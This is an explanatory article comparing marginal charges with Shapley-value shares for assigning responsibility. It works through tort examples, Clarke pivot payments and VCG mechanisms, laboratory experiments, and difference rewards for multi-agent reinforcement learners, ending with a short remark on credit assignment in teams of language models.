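# Charging agents for their marginal harm instead of dividing responsibility into shares

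## What does it mean to charge an agent for the harm its action made necessary?

A marginal charge is a payment for the difference one agent's action made to a harm that several agents caused together. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs. The charge equals the harm that happened minus the harm that would have happened if this agent alone had acted differently. The more familiar alternative is to divide the total harm among everyone involved, so that their payments add up to the total.

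Several fields use the marginal rule under different names. In economics, it underlies the Clarke pivot payment, which people pay when their stated wishes change a collective decision. Engineers who train groups of learning programs use it to build "difference rewards". Courts apply a yes-or-no version when they ask whether the damage would have occurred but for the defendant's act. How agents' actions combine largely determines whether the marginal rule gives them better reasons to behave well than dividing responsibility does.

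### Harm functions and baselines

N is the set of all agents, and n is the number of agents. For any group of agents S, the harm function v gives v(S), the total harm that results when the agents in S do what they actually did and everyone else takes a baseline action. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, build such functions for tort cases, which are civil suits over wrongfully caused damage, and set the harm to zero when nobody acts wrongfully. Only v(N), the damage the victim suffered, is observable. The other values describe situations that did not happen, so someone has to estimate them.

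The charge depends heavily on the baseline action, which is what the agent is supposed to have done instead. Suppose a factory does 100 of damage without a filter and 40 with one (own figures). An owner who ran it without the filter made a difference of 100 if the baseline is to shut the factory, and of 60 if the baseline is to run it with due care, which here means using the filter. The two main liability rules in law also treat care differently. Under strict liability, an agent pays for harm it caused however careful it was, so an owner who fitted the filter still owes 40. Under negligence, an agent pays only if it took less than due care, so the same owner owes nothing.

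Computer scientists have chosen other baselines. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares what an agent did with the best the agent could have done given the others' behaviour, which is a demanding standard.

Once v is in place, the quantities that matter are short to write down. The marginal charge of agent i is

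v(N) − v(N without i),

the actual harm minus the harm that would have occurred had i alone taken its baseline action. An agent is pivotal if its own action, with the others' actions fixed, changed the outcome. The stand-alone harm of agent i is v(i), the harm its action would cause if every other agent took its baseline action. A share is a part of the total harm that some rule assigns to one agent, under the condition that all the parts add up to v(N). Economists call the adding-up property budget balance. (Game theorists often call it "efficiency", which is confusing, because in the economics of law an efficient arrangement is the one with the greatest total benefit net of harm and cost.)

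There are endless ways to cut a total into shares. The best known is the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Imagine the agents arriving one at a time in a random order, and note how much harm each adds on arrival. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all the orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. As a formula, writing s for the number of agents in S:

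Shapley value of i = sum, over every group S that leaves i out, of (s! (n − s − 1)! / n!) × (v(S with i) − v(S)).

The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in S have arrived before i, and the bracket after it is what i then adds.

### Three ways to cause a harm of 100

Two agents, A and B, have together caused a harm of 100. That total is compatible with quite different stories. Perhaps each dumped waste that killed 50 worth of fish, and the losses simply add. Perhaps each released a chemical that is harmless until it meets the other, so that the harm is jointly necessary: it occurs only if both act. Or each lit a fire big enough to burn down the same house. Then the harm is overdetermined, meaning that the same harm would still have occurred had any one of the agents refrained. (The figures are own calculations.)

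| Case | Harm if A or B acts alone | Harm if both act | Marginal charge of each | Sum of marginal charges | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Jointly necessary | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Overdetermined | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Marginal charges add up to the total harm only in the additive case. With the chemicals, each agent could have prevented all the harm, so each pays for all of it, and the two payments come to twice the damage. With the fires, neither agent made any difference given what the other did, so neither pays. Triantafyllou and colleagues note, in a more general setting, that scoring agents by marginal contribution can assign more blame than there was loss, or very little when only coordinated changes would have improved matters.

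The Shapley shares are 50 and 50 in every row. With two agents, each agent's share is half its stand-alone harm plus half its marginal charge. An arsonist who arrives first adds 100 and one who arrives second adds 0. With the chemicals, the first to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 100. The average is 50 in both cases, so the share doesn't show which kind of harm occurred. Any other rule that treats equals equally and whose shares add up to 100 must also give A and B 50 each, because they are interchangeable in each row.

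### A Shapley value step by step

The blindness may remain even when the agents differ. In an example from Ferey and Dehez, three firms pour a chemical into a pond where someone raises salmon. The fish die above 75 units. Firm 1 has poured in 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 have poured in 30 each. Suppose the salmon are worth 100.

To find firm 1's Shapley value, go through the groups it might join:

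- If it arrives first (probability 1/3), the pond holds 50 units and the fish live, so it adds 0.
- If only firm 2 is there before it (probability 1/6), the level rises from 30 to 80 and the fish die, so it adds 100.
- If only firm 3 is there before it (probability 1/6), the same happens and it adds 100.
- If both are there before it (probability 1/3), the level rises from 60 to 110, and again it adds 100.

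Firm 1's value is the weighted sum 0 + 16.7 + 16.7 + 33.3, or about 66.7. Firm 2 adds harm only when it arrives after firm 1 and before firm 3, which has probability 1/6, so its value is about 16.7, and firm 3's is the same. The marginal charges are 100 for firm 1 and nothing for the other two, because just as many fish would have died if only one of them had stayed away. Ferey and Dehez think it would hardly be fair to charge firm 1 for everything, since it needed one of the others to reach the lethal level.

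In another of their cases, a bridge collapses under 16 units of weight or more. A train weighs 10, and three people have placed weights of 6, 3 and 3 on the bridge. With the train on the bridge, the heaviest weight is enough to make it collapse, and so are the two lighter ones together. Going through the orders again gives Shapley shares of 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7, the same as at the pond (own calculation). But every marginal charge is zero here, because nobody could have prevented the collapse alone, whereas one agent at the pond could have prevented the harm. So unequal agents get unequal shares, but the shares still leave out what each agent could have prevented.

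The case for the Shapley value rests mostly on its being the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the payments add up to the total, agents whose actions never matter pay nothing, agents in identical positions pay the same, and two separate harms yield the same payments whether a court settles them together or apart. Ferey and Dehez give the last condition some weight because courts are already supposed to treat divisible harms separately under American tort doctrine. All four conditions concern how to divide a bill after the fact, and none covers how agents will act once they expect to be charged.

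Marginal charges also require less information than the Shapley formula. For ten agents, they require ten hypothetical harms, one for each agent's absence. The Shapley formula uses the harm for every possible group of agents, which means 1,022 hypothetical harms in addition to the actual one (own calculation), although symmetry can often reduce the work.

### Submodular and supermodular harm

The fires and the chemicals are extreme examples of two general patterns. A harm function is submodular if an agent adds less harm when others also act, as when an arsonist adds 100 alone but 0 when joined by the other. It is supermodular if an agent adds more harm when others also act, as when each chemical adds 0 alone but 100 when combined with the other. More exactly, v is submodular if agent i always adds at least as much harm to a group S as to any larger group T that contains S but not i, and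 supermodular if i always adds at most as much. Additive harm satisfies both definitions.

Whether marginal charges exceed the total harm, v(N), depends on how the agents' harms combine. If the agents arrive one at a time, in any order, the harms they add on arrival sum to v(N). An agent's marginal charge is the harm it would add if it arrived last. Under submodular harm, an agent adds the least when it arrives last, so the marginal charges sum to v(N) or less. Under supermodular harm it adds the most, so they sum to v(N) or more.

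Ferey and Dehez borrow a case from the American Law Institute's summary of tort law in which three people lean on a car parked at the top of a mountain, and any two of them are enough to push it over. Each person adds no harm when pushing alone, the loss of the whole car when one other person is pushing, and no harm when two others are. Harms with a threshold often behave like this, so whether one more agent matters depends on how close the others have already come to the threshold.

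The supermodular pattern appears in a milder form in a probabilistic case from Mu and Najib (2026), *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. Two autonomous vehicles approach a snowy junction. If they brake, the first still fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The probability of a crash is 1 if neither brakes, 0.6 if only the second brakes, 0.2 if only the first does, and 0.12 if both do. Mu and Najib take as the baseline the action that makes a crash least likely, which here is braking. Their Shapley degrees of responsibility are 0.64 for the first vehicle and 0.24 for the second, which add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that braking could have removed. If neither brakes, the marginal differences are the reductions in risk from each vehicle braking alone, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 (own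 calculation), which total 1.2. Both measures are higher for the first vehicle because its better grip gave it more power to prevent the crash.

The usual way to predict how agents will respond to a charge is to find a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. Mu and Najib compute such equilibria for agents that weigh their rewards against the responsibility they would bear. If each of the two arsonists gets something out of lighting a fire and faces a marginal charge of zero, then both lighting fires is an equilibrium, so a zero charge can fail to deter them.

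### Degrees of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a well-known measure of how far an agent was from being pivotal, which is neither a marginal charge nor a share. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the agent pivotal, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or zero if its action was not a cause.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six is pivotal, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. The degrees need not add up to one. They come to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the unanimous one (own arithmetic). Payments based on these degrees would have the same mismatch with the total as marginal charges.

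For the harms in the table, the degree is 1 for each of the two chemicals and 1/2 for each of the two fires. So the measure separates jointly necessary from overdetermined harm, which the Shapley shares did not, and it stays above zero where the marginal charge is zero. But it depends only on the smallest set of changes that would make an agent pivotal. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) points out an odd result of measures of this type: a component that is pivotal in a single set of three changes gets more responsibility than one that is pivotal in hundreds of sets of four. The Shapley value reverses this ranking because it counts all the sets.

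Chockler and Halpern's measure can also use facts that a harm function leaves out. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. If the rocks land together, each thrower has degree 1/2. If Suzy's rock lands first and the causal model includes that fact, Billy's throw is not a cause and his degree is zero. The harm function is the same in both cases, because one bottle breaks whether one or both of them throw. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, don't regard leaving out the order of impact as a loss. In their version, two assassins fire at the same moment, neither knowing about the other, and they argue that we would hold both responsible whichever bullet hits first. That seems right for assassins, but it is less clear for a court deciding who should pay for a bottle.

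The quantities so far are all assessed after the fact, but agents choose beforehand, with incomplete knowledge. Chockler and Halpern therefore define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given its beliefs before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. *Causation and Foreseeability* (Ben-Shahar 1999) draws a similar distinction between retrospective and prospective causation in the economics of tort law. One can likewise compute an expected marginal charge by comparing the expected harm with and without the action.

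Charging agents for the marginal harm they expected to cause can still leave a group's harm almost entirely uncharged. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each is nearly certain that at least ten others will, so each expects to make almost no difference, and an individual measure of blame is close to zero for all of them. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group, asking how much it could have lowered the risk and how hard it would have been to coordinate. If the fishermen have no common language, the group's blame is small as well. They then divide any blame the group bears among its members by the Shapley value.

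## How does the Clarke pivot payment work?

The Clarke pivot payment is a marginal charge on people's reports of what they want. Suppose a group has to make one choice for everybody, such as whether to build a road. Each member reports how much each option is worth to them. A member whose report changes the choice pays what the others lose from the change, and a member whose report doesn't change it pays nothing. The action is the report, and the baseline action is making no report.

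### From auctions to public projects

Three economists worked out the payment in stages, mostly without knowing of one another. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann 2016) begins with William Vickrey, who in 1961 described a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In an example from *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* (Narahari 2012), five bidders value an item at 20, 15, 12, 10 and 6. The first bidder wins and pays 15, the item's value to the bidder who would otherwise have won it. A bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not the price they pay, so nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them.

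Vickrey's paper also contained a more general scheme for whole markets, in which buyers paid the marginal social cost of each unit and sellers received its marginal social value. Vickrey saw no way to avoid the deficit this scheme ran, and turned to auctions.

In 1971 Edward Clarke applied the idea to public goods, things like clean air that everyone gets or nobody does. Paul Samuelson had argued in 1954 that a person could hope to gain by misstating what such goods were worth to them, and many economists had concluded that looking for a remedy was pointless. Theodore Groves came to the problem from the study of teams. He argued in his 1970 dissertation that team members behave efficiently if each would receive the entire benefit of the team's output, and he published "Incentives in Teams" in 1973. According to Tideman and Plassmann, Groves and a co-author proposed Clarke's mechanism again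 in 1975 without having heard of it, and nobody connected these separate lines of work until that year. Economists now call the general family Groves mechanisms or VCG mechanisms, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, and they call the version with Clarke's payment the pivotal mechanism.

### The procedure and the proof

The planner first collects from every agent a reported value, in money, for every option. It then chooses x*, the option with the highest reported total. To find what agent i owes, write R(x) for the total that all the other agents report for option x. Then

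Clarke payment of i = (highest value of R(x) over all options) − R(x*).

The first term is the best the others could have done if i's report had not counted, and the second is what they get from the option chosen. The lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, set this beside the general Groves payment, in which any function h of the others' reports may take the place of the first term:

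Groves payment of i = h(the others' reports) − R(x*).

Under every payment of this form, reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other report could leave the agent better off, whatever the others do. The proof is short. Let w(x) be what option x is truly worth to agent i. After paying, i is left with

w(x*) + R(x*) − h.

Agent i's report affects only which option becomes x*, because h and the function R both come from the other agents' reports. So i would like the planner to pick the option with the highest w(x) + R(x). The planner picks the option with the highest sum of i's reported value and R(x). If i reports w truthfully, the two sums are the same, so the planner's choice is the best one for i.

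The argument assumes that agents measure value and money on one scale and that they don't coordinate their reports, since collusion can defeat the mechanism. Conversely, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that if agents might hold any values at all, a mechanism that chooses efficiently and makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy has to use a Groves payment. A designer who wants both properties can therefore choose only h.

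### A project with one supporter or two

Suppose A values a project at +60, B at −40 and C at −10. Not having the project is worth 0 to each. The reported total is +10, so the project goes ahead. Without A's report, the best option for B and C would have been no project, which is worth 0 to them together, while the project is worth −50. So A is pivotal and pays 0 − (−50) = 50, which leaves it 10 better off. The project would still have gone ahead without B's report or without C's, so neither of them pays.

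| True values | Total with project | Decision | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A +60, B −40, C −10 | +10 | goes ahead | A pays 50 |
| Two supporters at +60 each, B −40, C −10 | +70 | goes ahead | nobody pays |
| A +45, B −40, C −10 | −5 | stops | B pays 35, C pays 5 |

Lying doesn't help anyone in the first row. If A understates its value as 45, the project stops and A loses its gain of 10. If A claims 1,000, it still pays 50. B could avoid a loss of 40 by reporting −55 and stopping the project, but B would then be pivotal and would owe 50, the project's combined value to A and C. (All figures are my own calculations.)

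In the third row, the people who pay are the ones the project would have hurt, because B's objection deprives A and C of a project worth 35 to them, and the formula treats this like any other loss. *Pigou and Clarke join hands* (Sinn 1993) applies the payment to a river that carries waste from treatment plants down to waterworks that supply drinking water. The treatment plants pay a price for each unit of waste above a level the authority has fixed beforehand. Each waterworks pays a preassigned share of the cleanup cost, plus a Clarke payment for any net loss its report causes everyone else. So the polluters pay an ordinary pollution tax, and the pivot payment is meant to stop the victims from exaggerating.

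### When a zero charge does no damage

In the second row, two agents each value the project at 60, as A did. The project would still go ahead with only one of them, because 60 − 50 = +10. Neither agent is pivotal, so neither pays for the overdetermined loss of 50 that B and C still bear in total.

Narahari describes an auction that behaves the same way. A seller offers two different items. One bidder wants only the pair and values it at 10, and two others want one item each. If those two value their items at 5 each, there is a tie, and if the seller decides it in their favour, each pays 5. If they value their items at 10 each, they win outright. They then pay nothing, and the seller earns no revenue, because either of them alone would have matched the 10 offered for the pair.

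The decisions are still efficient. With two supporters, the project is worth 120 to them and costs the others 50, so it should go ahead. The planner decides this by adding up the reports, and the payments only have to keep the agents reporting truthfully. A payment of zero does that as well as any other, because the proof above doesn't depend on whether the agent is pivotal.

The outcome can differ when agents choose their own acts without a planner. Suppose two agents can each do something that brings it 20. If either or both act, B and C together lose 50 (own figures). A planner with true reports would compare a gain of 40 with a loss of 50 and allow neither act. Under marginal charges alone, both acting is a Nash equilibrium, as it was for the two arsonists, and it brings a net loss of 10. Neither acting is also an equilibrium, because a lone actor would have to pay 50 for a gain of 20.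 Both outcomes are stable under the marginal charge, which gives the agents no way to move from the worse one to the better one.

Vickrey himself wanted to charge for acts. Tideman and Plassmann quote a 1968 passage on road accidents in which he argues that it would be most efficient for everyone whose action was needed for the damage to pay for all the damage done to others, regardless of fault and with no reduction for their own injuries. His one reservation was that accident losses can be catastrophic compared with what the people involved own. A collision usually requires both drivers' actions, so neither driver's charge falls to zero. Engineers later applied the same formula to the actions of learning programs, where the harm may be of any kind.

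### Where the money goes

A's payment of 50 in the first row equals what B and C lose, but only because A is the sole supporter. With two supporters, the payments total 0 although the loss is still 50. Total payments can also exceed the loss. In Narahari's example, five bidders who value an item at 20, 15, 12, 10 and 6 compete for three identical items, and the three winners pay 10 each, or 30 in total. If none of the winners had bid, the two losers would have got items worth 16 to them in total (own calculation). The payments exceed this loss because each winner pays for displacing the same bidder, the one who values an item at 10.

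Even when A's payment of 50 equals B's and C's combined losses, the planner can't simply hand it to them, because B's truthfulness depended on having no stake in what A pays. If each victim received its reported loss, B could report −49 instead of −40. The total would still be positive, at +1, so the project would go ahead, A would owe 59, and B would collect 49 for a harm of 40. C has the same incentive, and if both add 9 to their losses, the total drops to −8 and a worthwhile project doesn't go ahead (own calculations).

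Martin Bailey suggested a partial solution in 1997, which is to refund each person a fraction of the revenue that the planner would have collected in that person's absence. The person's own report can't influence this amount. Tideman and Plassmann give the fraction as (N − 2)/(N − 1)², where N is the number of people, and they note that the refunds will generally leave some money over or create a small deficit. The refunds also don't reliably compensate people for their losses. With N = 3, the fraction is 1/4. Without B, A would have paid 10, so B, who lost 40, gets 2.5. Without C, A would have paid 40, so C, who lost 10, gets 10 (own calculations).

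Green and Laffont showed that if agents might hold any values, no choice of the refund h makes the payments sum to zero while keeping the decision efficient and truth-telling dominant. Narahari proves that the payments can balance if the planner already knows some agent's values. That agent needs no incentive to be honest, so it can absorb whatever the others pay or receive. A treasury can absorb the difference in much the same way. Sinn settles it through the general government budget, with transfers chosen so that neither polluters nor victims perceptibly gain or lose from them.

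Another method gives up dominance, so truth is a person's best report only if the others are truthful too. Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, proposed in 1979 to charge each person for the expected harm of their report instead of the actual harm. Because this charge depends only on the person's own report, the planner can distribute it among the others and balance the budget exactly. But the planner has to know what each person believes about the others, which Tideman and Plassmann regard as the method's major shortcoming.

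### Hidden actions before the reports

So far the agents' values have been fixed, but agents can often change them beforehand, for example through research, negative campaigns or control of patents. In *Mechanism Design with General Ex-Ante Investments*, Matsushima and Noda (2020) study a planner who announces a mechanism, after which the agents take costly actions that nobody else observes. These actions change the probabilities of the values the agents later report. Matsushima and Noda prove that the pivotal mechanism generically (in all but special cases) fails to induce efficient actions, even when there is only one kind of action to choose.

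The first term of the Clarke payment is to blame. Under truthful reports, agent i ends up with

(highest total for everyone, i included) − (highest total for the others without i),

which is i's marginal contribution. At the reporting stage i can't touch the amount after the minus sign. Earlier it may be able to, and anything that makes the others worse off without i makes i's contribution look larger.

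Suppose A wants to build on a plot that B and C use as a garden. The building is worth 60 to A, and the garden is worth 40 to B and 10 to C. A builds, pays 50 and keeps 10. Now suppose A secretly poisons the soil first, at a cost of 5, so that the garden is worth only 20 to B and C combined. A still builds, but pays 20 and keeps 60 − 20 − 5 = 35. A is 25 better off for having poisoned the soil, even though doing so cost society 5 (own figures).

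The remedy is to replace the first term with a fixed fee, which Matsushima and Noda call the pure-VCG mechanism. Each agent receives the others' total at the chosen option and pays the fee. With a fee of 45, A pays 45 if it builds, whether or not it has poisoned the soil, so poisoning only loses it 5. A ends up with everyone's total minus a constant, so it gains from an earlier action exactly when society does. The planner must count what the garden is actually worth, not the loss from building on it. Otherwise a ruined garden would again count as a smaller loss, and A would again have a reason to poison the soil.

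Matsushima and Noda credit earlier work by Krähmer and Strausz and by Athey and Segal for showing that pure VCG always induces efficient actions. They add that no other mechanism does so if each agent can shift the probabilities in every direction. In narrower settings, the pivot payment can be enough. They cite several papers in which a second-price auction leads bidders with private values to invest efficiently.

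The fixed fee also has drawbacks. The planner must set it before knowing the values, so it may be more than an agent would willingly pay, or so low that the planner has to pay the agent. The planner must also commit to the fee in advance, because the pivot payment would bring in more revenue once agents have acted, and agents who expect the planner to switch to it will choose inefficient actions.

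### What people did in the laboratory

The proof shows that reporting true values is the best strategy, but people may not discover this. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, ran what seems to be the first well-controlled test. Their subjects, in groups of five or ten, were told the rule and knew only their own values. Fewer than 10% of the bids were truthful, according to the summary by Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018) in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*. Misreporting cost much more than Attiyeh and his colleagues had expected, and they could not explain the result.

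Kawagoe and Mori (2001), in *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, linked untruthful reporting to the zero charge. In any one situation, some untruthful reports do just as well as the truth. One of the two supporters above could report 60, 600 or 0 and still get the same project and pay nothing. Telling the truth is the better strategy only when all possible situations are considered, and a subject who sees a few rounds gets little feedback showing this. Kawagoe and Mori varied how much subjects knew about their payoffs. With no extra information, results were poor. When each subject experienced a variety of true values, bids came closer to the truth. When subjects received detailed payoff tables, many more of them bid truthfully, with the share rising from 16% to 47% according to Homma and colleagues.

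Homma and colleagues gave their subjects only the tables, without explaining the rule. Forty students in Tokyo played the pivotal mechanism in changing pairs for twenty rounds, making 400 decisions. The project cost 20, split equally, and was worth 9 to one student and 13 to the other. After paying 10 each, the first student loses 1 and the second gains 3, so the second is pivotal and owes a tax of 1 if both are truthful. Each student could also report one unit below the truth, which always paid the same as reporting truthfully. Both students in a pair chose one of these dominant reports in 61% of the decisions. Many of the mistakes were harmless, because the pair reached some Nash equilibrium in 93% of the decisions, and in all of those the project went ahead, as it should have.

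Another forty students faced the same project under a simpler rule. Each student in a pair offered a contribution, and the project went ahead if the two offers covered the cost. Otherwise, both got their money back. These pairs built the project in 79% of decisions, less often than under the pivotal mechanism, but earned more on average. The pivot tax explains much of the difference in earnings, since it left a pair with 41 units instead of the possible 42 even when both students told the truth. The low-value student also ended up with 19 units after starting with 20, because the tax did not go to them as compensation.

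The pivotal mechanism's advantage in reaching the right decision doesn't look robust. In the main comparison in the journal version of *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, students received an explanation of the rules instead of tables, and the two mechanisms did not differ significantly in how often they led to the right decision. An earlier version by Homma, Wakayama and colleagues (2017) also tested students who didn't know each other's values, the case the pivotal mechanism is meant for. There it led to the right decision more often, but it also more often left students worse off than if there had been no project. These were small projects with two people each, so the results may not carry over to larger groups.

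Some of the untruthful reports in the sessions with tables may have been deliberate. The low-value student reported 10 instead of 9 in 70 of the 400 decisions. That report costs the student nothing, and with it the partner is no longer pivotal and so escapes the tax.

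## How do difference rewards and wonderful-life utility charge learning agents?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually favours the actions that brought higher numbers. It has no private values for a planner to ask about. The designer of a group of such programs must decide what number each one receives. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, looked for the best choice when the designer cares only about how well the whole group does.

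### The noise in a shared reward

One option is to reward every agent with the group's total, G, which Wolpert and Tumer call the world utility. G can include harms as negative amounts. An agent that raises its own reward then also raises the group's total, so the agents' goals don't conflict. But in a large group, most of the variation in G comes from what the other agents did.

Suppose 100 agents each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, and G is the sum of their choices. Choosing 1 instead of 0 adds 1 to G, but the other 99 choices make G vary with a standard deviation of about 5. An agent would have to try each option about 200 times before the difference in average G was likely to reach two standard errors. In a group of ten, about 18 tries of each would be enough (own calculations). Real learners face a harder problem because the other agents change their behaviour as they learn, so old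 observations go out of date.

Wolpert and Tumer compare the shared reward to stock options. Options give an employee a reason to help the company, but in a large company the employee can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

### Subtracting what the others did

The difference reward keeps the incentive and removes much of the noise:

D_i = G(actual actions) − G(actions with agent i's replaced by a baseline).

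Now let agent i switch from one action to another while the others keep theirs. The second term contains only the others' actions and the baseline, so it stays the same, and therefore

change in D_i = change in G.

An action that earns the agent 3 more is worth 3 more to the group. This holds for any subtracted amount that doesn't depend on i's action, which is the same freedom a Groves mechanism has in choosing h. If G counts only harm, as a negative number, D_i is the marginal charge with its sign reversed. Unlike the Clarke payment, D_i holds the others' actions fixed.

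With a baseline of 0, the difference reward in the coin example is the agent's own choice, 0 or 1, so trying each option once is enough to see which is better. This is the ideal case, because the agents' choices add. If actions interact, the others still affect D_i, but whatever agent i can't influence cancels out. Wolpert and Tumer measure the remaining effect as "opacity", which is roughly how strongly a reward responds to the others' actions compared with the agent's own. They note that in general a designer can't bring opacity to zero for every agent and also keep all the rewards aligned with G.

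### Wonderful-life and aristocrat utility

Wonderful-life utility is a difference reward whose baseline the designer fixes in advance. The baseline is often a null action, as if the agent had never existed. The name comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The baseline can also be an action the agent could never take.

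Aristocrat utility instead holds the other agents' actions fixed and subtracts from G its average over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. It measures how much better the agent's action was than its usual behaviour.

In an invented example, a factory can shut, run with a filter, or run without one. Given what its neighbours are doing, the total benefit minus harm is 50, 90 or 40 respectively. If the factory has so far chosen each option equally often, the average is 60.

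| Reward | Shut | Run with filter | Run without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared total G | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| Wonderful-life, baseline "shut" | 0 | 40 | −10 |
| Wonderful-life, baseline "run with filter" | −40 | 0 | −50 |
| Aristocrat | −10 | 30 | −20 |

The charge for running without the filter is 10, 50 or 20, depending on the baseline. But running with the filter is the best action in every row, always scoring 40 more than shutting and 50 more than running without the filter. The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal to someone who has to pay the charge, but for a learner it mostly affects how noisy the signal is.

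Aristocrat utility has the advantage of being less noisy. Suppose acting adds 10 or 30 to the total, with equal chance, depending on what the others do. With "do nothing" as the baseline, the agent earns 10 or 30 when it acts and 0 when it doesn't. If it acts half the time, its aristocrat utility is 5 or 15 when it acts and −5 or −15 when it doesn't. Under both baselines, acting is better by 20 on average. But if the agent estimates this difference from one try of each action, the standard deviation of its estimate is 10 with the "do nothing" baseline and about 7 with the average baseline (own calculation).

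Aristocrat utility depends on how often the agent takes each action. As the agent learns from this reward, those frequencies change, so the reward is no longer the aristocrat utility for its new behaviour. To work around this, Wolpert and Tumer use wonderful-life utility with a fixed baseline close to the average action.

### The El Farol experiments

They tested this on a version of Brian Arthur's El Farol problem, in which people decide whether to go to a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded. In their version, every agent goes out a set number of nights each week, from one to six, and chooses among seven schedules. A night with y people contributes y × e^(−y/c) to G, which is highest when y equals c.

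In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper on the same problem, Wolpert and Tumer used 60 agents, averaged the results over 20 runs, and set c to 3 when each agent went out once a week. With these numbers, spreading the agents evenly over the week gives a total of about 3.4. The best arrangement crowds 42 agents into one night so that the other 18 can enjoy the remaining six nights in groups of three, for a total of about 6.6 (own calculations).

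If an agent left the crowd to become the fourth person on one of the good nights, that night's contribution would drop from 1.10 to 1.05. The agent's difference reward, measured against staying home, would be −0.05. In the crowd its difference reward is almost exactly 0, so it does better to stay. If the agent were instead rewarded with the enjoyment of its own night, moving would raise its reward from about 0 to 1.05, and the good nights would soon fill up. The shared reward also favours staying, but the agent would have to notice a drop of 0.05 in the total while 59 others were experimenting (own calculations).

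The learners were deliberately simple. Each estimated the reward for each of its seven schedules, giving recent weeks more weight, and chose a schedule at random, favoring those with higher estimates. Wolpert and Tumer compared the shared reward with wonderful-life utility under three baselines: staying home all week, attending all seven nights, and attending a fraction of every night equal to the average (one seventh when agents go out once a week).

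In the 2001 paper's one-night version, groups using the average baseline quickly reached the best possible total, while those using the stay-home baseline reached a fairly good one. The average baseline did well however many nights agents went out. The all-nights baseline did badly when agents went out rarely, but caught up at six nights, where it is almost the same as the average baseline. The shared reward did poorly throughout, even though Wolpert and Tumer used the learning settings that suited it best. When they varied the group size, the shared reward was adequate for small groups but fell behind as the number of agents rose into the hundreds.

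The stay-home baseline is close to what economists call "endogenizing externalities", which means making each agent bear the effects it has on everyone else. It always did worse than the average baseline, and Wolpert and Tumer took this as evidence of a shortcoming in the economic approach, which ignores noise. The criticism seems fair for agents that must learn by trial and error, but it doesn't apply to agents that already know what their actions do, because by the identity above the two baselines give them exactly the same incentives. The stay-home baseline is also easier to use because it requires only the attendance on the nights the agent went out, whereas the average baseline requires central information about all seven nights.

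These were small simulations by the inventors of the method, with one kind of learner. Later work on a similar problem, which Tumer also co-wrote, ranked the rewards in the same order. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014), 100 agents spread themselves over five sections of a beach, each most enjoyable with seven people. Agents rewarded by the enjoyment of their own section did badly, those with the shared total did significantly better, and those with difference rewards did better still. Adding hand-written hints about where each agent should go made learning with difference rewards 23.8 times faster, so removing the noise had not made the problem easy.

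Exact alignment with G may not always be worth keeping. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, studied groups of 50 agents whose actions set off a longer chain of events. Computing the second term exactly would have required rerunning the system for every agent, so they looked for substitutes that took less computation. Some that were not quite aligned with G consistently did better than aligned ones because they were much less noisy.

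### Two rovers at one target

Two rovers are observing the same target, which is worth 10 however many rovers see it. If either one were removed, the team would still have 10, so each rover's difference reward is 10 − 10 = 0. Another target nearby is worth 4. If one rover goes there, the team's total rises to 14 and that rover's reward rises from 0 to 14 − 10 = 4, which equals the team's gain. The rover that stays now gets 14 − 4 = 10, because no other rover is observing its target (own figures).

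The zero reward is useful here because a redundant rover loses nothing by leaving to do other work. When the redundant contribution is a harm, as in the two arsonists' fire, a zero gives the agents no reason to stop. Zero rewards can also cause problems when agents produce benefits. If a target needs two observers at once, a rover that goes there alone earns nothing for it. A later reward called D++ was designed to solve this problem.

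### Credit in teams of language models

Training a team of language models raises the same problem, because often only the team's final answer gets a score. Each action is a whole message, so there are too many alternatives to list, but the designer can often rerun the team with one message changed or removed.

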